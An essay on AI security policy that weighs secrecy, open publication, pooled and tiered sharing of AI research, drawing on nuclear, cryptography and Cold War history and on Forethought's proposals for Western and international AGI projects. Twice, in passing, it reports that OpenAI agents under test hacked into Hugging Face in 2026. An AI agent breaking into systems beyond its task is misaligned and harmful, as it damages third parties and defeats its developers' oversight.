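The lag between the best models and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long a head start lasts. Epoch AI estimates it at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. After that, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a model with similar abilities, and its developer can't withdraw it or ensure that its safeguards stay in place.

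These figures don't measure how far behind other developers would be if they relied only on their own discoveries. Some open-weight developers may have benefited from distillation or leaks, and if so, perfect security would lengthen the gap. On the other hand, rival companies may have better models than they have released, so the closest one may be less than four months behind. Standard tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice.

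Stolen methods are also less valuable when the leader's lead is short. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing algorithmic secrets could help China as much as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He assumed that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and that American companies would be years ahead without the theft. The table applies his rate to shorter leads.

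| Lead in methods | Equivalent increase in computing power |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

If rivals are only four to seven months behind in methods, stealing everything the leaders know would help them as much as having one and a half to two times as much hardware. That is a considerable gain, but far less than Aschenbrenner feared. The calculation is rough, because a gap in what models can do is not the same as a gap in methods. It also assumes steady progress, so it would badly underestimate the value of a single discovery that nobody else was close to making.

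By this measure, secrecy is much shorter-lived for AI than it was for the bomb. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry and took four years after Hiroshima to test its own bomb, but AI developers already have much of the equipment they need and can reuse it for each new model.

### Using the months

A few months can be valuable if used well. In cybersecurity, for instance, a developer can give defenders early access to a model that finds weaknesses in software. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected companies and to organisations that maintain important software. They could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool.

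Restricted release also makes distillation harder, because the developer knows who its customers are and has fewer to watch. It gives less protection against leaks, as Mistral's experience with its early customer shows. And it can't prevent accidents during development, such as when OpenAI agents still being tested hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

The delay is most useful for software that a few firms can update for everybody, such as a web browser. For other software, thousands of organisations have to install the repair themselves after it is written. RAND describes ransomware still breaking into computers between 2015 and 2018 through weaknesses known since 2010 to 2012. The theft of data from LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a weakness in a media program that an employee had not updated on a home computer, although the weakness had been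 repaired more than two years earlier.

Four to seven months is therefore enough to protect many of the most important systems, but not the large number of neglected ones. Hospitals and small firms with old software will still be vulnerable when open-weight models catch up. A restricted release would help them more if part of the time were spent installing fixes, which is slower and more tedious than finding the weaknesses.

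## How should research on dangerous technology be shared?

Developers can share a dangerous tool with only some people, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Researchers can also publish everything they find, a government can do the work in secret, or several governments or companies can pool their work in one project. Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also slows research and hides mistakes.

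### What secrecy costs

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 patent applications. The inventors could not disclose their inventions or receive patents until the office lifted the orders, which it did en masse at the end of the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used this episode to study how compulsory secrecy affects invention.

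Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross explains in a summary of the work that some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time, especially those outside the wartime research effort. The orders also kept products off the market, and later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for long. Patents are an imperfect measure because a firm that stops patenting may keep inventing in secret, but other inventors still can't build on that work. Gross finds that the orders did apparently achieve their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

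An agency can also keep a discovery secret but make little use of it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that the receiver could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the NSA, but neither told the public.

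Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method that Cocks had. Mathematicians then tried to break the method, which showed how far people could trust it, and companies later built online shopping and banking on it. GCHQ acknowledged its own discovery only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

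GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for about six years and a working method for about four. It gained little from either, partly because computers were still too slow. As an eavesdropping agency, it may also have been glad that nobody else could use strong encryption yet. But secrecy could only delay the method's discovery by others, and during those years nobody outside GCHQ could test or improve it.

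Secrecy does not always hold research back. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, set out to explain why secretive agencies have produced some radical inventions despite discouraging their staff from sharing ideas. Their model has a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who decides whether to use it. A pilot study would show whether the idea is any good, but it has a political cost, *k*, such as a scandal over wasted money. Using the result has another cost, *c*. Whoever takes a decision bears its full cost, while the other person bears only a fraction, *x*. Let *λ* be the chance that the pilot persuades the manager to go ahead, and *b* the benefit they would then expect. The manager approves an open pilot only if

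*λ*(*b* − *c*) > *k*.

In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot without asking, and will do so if

*λ*(*b* − *xc*) > *k*.

Suppose that *b* is 10, *c* is 6, *k* is 1, *x* is a quarter and *λ* is 20 per cent. The manager expects to gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from the pilot, which is less than its cost, *k*, and so refuses. The researcher expects to gain 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7 and runs it secretly. If it succeeds, the manager is happy to approve the project. The two want exactly the same thing, but secrecy lets them split the blame. The manager also has a reason not to look, because a manager who doesn't know about the pilot bears only a quarter of *k* and expects to gain 0.55, while one who found out would have to stop it and would gain nothing.

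Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two programmes from the early Cold War. Donald Quarles, the head of the US Air Force, would not let engineers build even a mock-up of a spy satellite without his approval. The satellite's supporters therefore arranged to cancel the project publicly and restart it under the CIA, where it became CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also changed officials' minds about satellites, so the case is not a clean test of the model. The other programme was MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control, in which Sidney Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had several chances to learn the details but never asked about them.

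In this model, researchers keep secrets from their own superiors, so it does not follow that classifying a large programme makes it more inventive. When a team works on a dangerous virus or an AI model, what it hides from its managers may be an accident that harms outsiders. Freedom from oversight is therefore much less attractive in such work than it was for a satellite.

### Classified or free

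American universities do most of their research openly, under a rule from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American campuses. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that open scientific exchange accounted for very little of the technology lost to the Soviets.

President Reagan's 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) covers fundamental research, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes as basic and applied research whose results scientists would typically publish. The directive does not cover classified work or later-stage development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Otherwise, researchers are free to publish it unless a statute restricts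 it.

The rule is very useful because scientists know before they begin what restrictions apply to their work, but it allows no middle course, such as the one the biosecurity board wanted for the H5N1 papers.

NSDD-189 is still in force. The National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) notes that a later memorandum reaffirmed it. But Mayer Brown (2026) warns university lawyers that recent government actions may narrow the freedom the directive gives, particularly when a project or a foreign collaborator poses a higher security risk.

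So far, Congress and the funding agencies have limited research collaboration mainly through conditions on funding. According to the Association of American Universities, the defence authorisation act for 2025 bars Defense Department funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a government list, and the act for 2026 extends the limits on such collaboration. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that the National Science Foundation plans to stop researchers from spending its grants on work with listed institutions, though the agency must consult the public first. Scientists can still publish their results, but the government has more say over whom they work with.

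The directive does little to help AI companies that want to share methods privately with foreign colleagues. It protects research that people ordinarily publish, which doesn't include methods a company keeps secret.

### Who can check the work, and who can leak it

The four arrangements differ in how many people can find mistakes in the work and how many can give it away.

| Arrangement | Who can check the work | Who can leak it | What happens if it leaks |
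|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone with the skill and equipment | Nobody, because it is already public | Anyone able to misuse the result can do so, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Secret national work | Cleared colleagues and a few overseers | Insiders, contractors and spies | A rival may have it for years before the owner notices |
| One pooled project | Staff and officials of every partner | Anyone with access at any partner | All the partners lose their lead at once |
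| Tiered access | Many people at the lower levels, few at the top | Anyone admitted to the level in question | That level is lost, but higher ones may survive |

Checking by outsiders matters for safety as well as for science. Because German physicists worked in secret during the war, nobody abroad could correct their faulty graphite measurement. That error benefited other countries, but a secret laboratory that misjudges how far a virus spreads, or whether an AI model will stay under control, could harm people far away.

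Pooling adds people who can check the work, but it also makes each partner depend on how well the others vet their staff. Suppose that four partners each hold a complete copy of the same secret. Three of them have a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, and the fourth has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.8 ≈ 25 per cent.

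Raising the fourth partner to the standard of the others would cut the chance to about 8 per cent, while making the other three perfect would still leave it at 20 per cent. The weakest partner largely determines the security of the whole project if that partner holds a complete copy. A spy service will also deliberately look for that partner. Groves learned this when he accepted Britain's word about Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy.

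### The plan to put dangerous nuclear work under one owner

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the State Department's second most senior official, how the world could control atomic energy. A group of advisers did most of the thinking. It was led by David Lilienthal, who ran the government's power company in Tennessee, and Robert Oppenheimer was the group's leading scientist. They reported in March.

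The advisers did not believe inspectors could police plants owned by rival countries, because the inspectors would have to guess whether a fuel plant's owner intended to make bombs. The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant dangerous enough to supply a weapons programme. Countries and companies could still do research with small quantities of nuclear material and operate safer reactors under licence.

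Under this arrangement, no country would be allowed to have its own enrichment plant, so an inspector who found one would not need to ask what it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that its staff would know more than anybody trying to cheat. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs.

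Poor vetting by one partner would have mattered less under this plan than in other pooled projects. The United States was to hand over its knowledge in stages to an organisation with staff from many countries, so the plan did not depend on keeping that knowledge secret. A disloyal engineer could have taken skills home, as Khan later did from the URENCO project, but his government would still have needed a forbidden plant to use them. Security therefore depended on detecting that plant in time. This was a reasonable bet in 1946, before centrifuges made enrichment plants much easier to hide.

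President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch added a demand for swift and certain punishment of violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were introduced. It also refused to give up its veto or to allow industry on Soviet soil to be owned by an organisation it expected Americans to dominate.

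At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote had little effect, and the talks petered out over the next two years.

Baruch's demand about the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but Acheson and Lilienthal's version would probably have failed as well. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his scientists started their first reactor a few days before the vote. Neither side could safely go first. By admitting inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, the Soviet Union would reveal its own programme and might get nothing in return. The Americans would have no way to make the Soviet Union comply if they gave up their bombs first.

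### One Western AI project or several?

Some American proposals would bring the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. The research organisation Forethought studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the US government merged the leading Western projects or shut down all but one.

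In their analysis, Davidson and Hadshar think that the weights of a single project would be harder to steal, because fewer security systems could fail and the project would have more money and closer help from government agencies. But they think China would also try harder to steal them, and perhaps sooner, before the defences were ready. They cannot say which effect would be larger. They expect centralisation to improve security more against weaker thieves than against China, because it makes theft harder for everyone but gives China in particular a stronger motive.

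Readers of their post disagreed with much of this. One argued that the security of several projects depends on the least secure one, and another illustrated the point with figures they admitted were invented. If an attack on a single project has a 50 per cent chance of success, an attacker that has to divide its resources among three projects might have a 33 per cent chance against each. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance against each fell to about 21 per cent. The calculation assumes that all three projects have equally valuable models, but stealing the third-best model may do much less harm than stealing the best.

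The dispute over size was harder to settle. Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that some weaknesses grow with the number of projects, such as the number of separate security systems, while others grow with the number of people and buildings, so a big enough single project could have more weaknesses in total than several smaller ones. A commenter objected that a fair comparison would hold total resources constant, in which case merging three companies would leave one set of software to check for flaws instead of three. The reply was that the government would probably not hold resources constant. If it merged three laboratories of 100 employees each and greatly increased their funding to beat China, the result might be one project with 1,000 staff rather than 300.

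Both sides have a point, because they are describing different policies. A merger alone should reduce the number of ways an attacker could get in, but a merger combined with a rush to expand could easily increase it and would leave less time to vet new staff. Headcount alone is also a poor guide to security. A project with 1,000 employees, 30 of whom can copy the weights, may be safer than three laboratories of 100 where everyone can, provided managers enforce the limit.

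Another commenter questioned whether China's motive would change. The commenter argued that a model with given abilities is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it, so the comparison should be between projects at the same level of ability. One of the pair replied that the merger itself could change the motive, because if the US government staked everything on AGI, Chinese leaders would have more reason to think that AGI mattered most. Flerov drew a similar conclusion from the absence of nuclear papers in 1942.

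A merger would at least keep overall security from depending on the most careless company, since one employer would vet everyone. But the government could also impose strict rules on several companies. Davidson and Hadshar expect that it could bring between two and five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps the fifth. They also regard the weakest-link comparison as somewhat irrelevant, because security only has to be good enough for the danger, and several projects might all achieve that.

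They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably be a mistake, mainly for reasons other than theft. It would give a few people a great deal of power and leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. When companies compete, engineers at one can examine another's model and complain. A single project might promise checks and balances, but these would only be policies, which a powerful project could ignore. Later in the same discussion, a commenter, apparently Davidson, still preferred two projects to one but also preferred two to six.

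### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in unusual detail a pooled project based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

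The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Members would agree not to train frontier models anywhere else. Countries outside the project that accepted this ban would get cheap access to its models and a share of its equity, partly to give them less reason to steal or race.

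Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make the project harder to secure than a purely American one. The proposed founders include all three original URENCO partners, and Khan got into URENCO through a Dutch subcontractor. But the design has a safeguard that URENCO lacked. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder only a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree. It would also put data centres in several countries, with half in the United States, and let the leaders of every founding member switch them off.

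Dividing the weights is mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, but it would also help protect against theft. Suppose that each founder has a 20 per cent chance of losing what it holds, independently of the others. If all nine held complete copies, there would be an 87 per cent chance of losing at least one. If a thief needed six of the nine parts, the chance of losing enough of them would be about 0.3 per cent. A single founder with poor vetting could then lose its part without giving away anything useful.

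This protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, a data centre has to put the weights together in usable form, so their security then depends on the people who work there and on the country that vets them. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because an engineer who knows how to train the model can't hold only a share of that knowledge. The security of the methods would therefore still depend heavily on the founder with the weakest security, unless the project kept most of its members' staff away from them, which would be awkward for partners who had paid for a share.

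Admitting China would make the problem worse. One reader of the earlier Forethought analysis doubted that anyone could stop members of a global project from passing its discoveries to secret laboratories at home, and wondered whether governments would put more effort into the shared project or the secret one. The Atomic Development Authority could have addressed this because a cheating government would still have needed a large plant, which is hard to hide. An AI project would need a way to detect hidden data centres, and they become harder to find as training becomes more efficient.

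The project also faces a sequencing problem, because countries would have to stop their own frontier training before they could be sure that the others had stopped. Forethought presents the design as tentative and expects many details to be wrong, but hopes the work will be useful if a sudden political change makes such a project possible.

### A secured national project and the limits of the law

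Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, favour building national security into any American superintelligence project from the start. In their study of American AI security, they are especially worried about foreign-made equipment and agents inside the laboratories, neither of which a private company can easily investigate. A data centre is also much harder to secure once it has been built.

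A national project would not rely on another government's background checks, but it would still rely on its own contractors and the firms that supply their parts. Acme, the American firm that let an uncleared messenger handle secret testimony, had passed the government's checks. Such a project should therefore identify the supplier or subcontractor with the weakest security, even if every employee is an American with a clearance.

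Keeping a project's staff quiet would be legally simple. People with access to secrets sign agreements not to reveal them, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court enforced one against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's permission. But people outside the project may make the same discoveries, and they have signed no such agreement.

The government might also try to classify AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect American courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The government would then have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

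In the *Progressive* case, the government could at least point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests. Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI when they wrote in September 2025. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face the following summer is better evidence that AI can do damage, but it would be hard to argue in court that the damage was irreparable. The harm would also have to result from the particular paper the government wanted to suppress, and most papers on AI methods could lead to a catastrophe only after several further steps.

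The law would probably treat weights and methods differently. Weights are machine instructions that no person can read, so Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to free speech probably does not cover them. It probably does cover training algorithms, because people write them, discuss them and teach them at universities. Part of the evidence is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. He won in the lower courts, but the case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

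The government could therefore restrict the release of a finished model more easily than an explanation of how to train one. It could require a licence for releases, with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. Officials would have to justify any refusal.

Speed would be another difficulty. No agency now has the authority to classify private AI research or license models in general, so Congress would have to pass a law. Under the usual procedure, a major new rule then goes through White House review for up to 90 days, public comment for 30 to 60 days and a second White House review for up to 90 days. That could take seven or eight months, longer than open-weight models seem to take to catch up with the best models. Unless Congress exempted the agency from these steps, a method might be widely known by the time officials finished a rule about it.

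### Sharing by level of danger

Tiered access is already routine for some kinds of data. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, lets anyone see summaries of many genetic studies but makes researchers apply for the records of individual participants. It does this to protect privacy, but the same approach can work for dangerous results. An AI developer might divide its work like this:

| What it shares | Who gets it |
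|---|---|
| Safety methods and general warnings about a new ability | Everyone |
| Detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities | Government testers and vetted staff at other developers |
| Use of a model with those abilities | Vetted defenders, on the developer's own computers |
| Model weights and the most valuable training methods | The few employees who need them |

Many people could then check the safety work, and a few independent experts could check the most dangerous claims. Neither secret national work nor the bird flu redactions allowed both kinds of checking.

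Somebody has to sort the results, though, and will sometimes make mistakes. Reports that are harmless separately may reveal a secret when read together, as the two versions of the Smyth Report did to Soviet readers. Scientists at the lower levels may also resent the arrangement, because people who contribute to shared research expect to get something back. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 to the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

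Details shared only within a trusted group can still get out if one member reveals them by accident, as happened in computer security in 2008. Early that year, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. He told the main software makers privately, and they released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month, to give everyone time to install the fixes. On 21 July another researcher published a good guess about the flaw. A security firm that Kaminsky had briefed then accidentally posted a confirmation, and attack software appeared within days.

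One firm's mistake ended the secrecy for everybody, and the least secure member of any tier can likewise expose whatever that tier holds. But by then the makers had kept the flaw secret for months, and fixes had been available for almost two weeks. A leak does less harm when the secret only has to last until people have protected themselves. Model weights and weapon designs stay dangerous for much longer, so the better protection is to keep the top tier very small and vet everyone in it to the same standard, whichever partner employs them.
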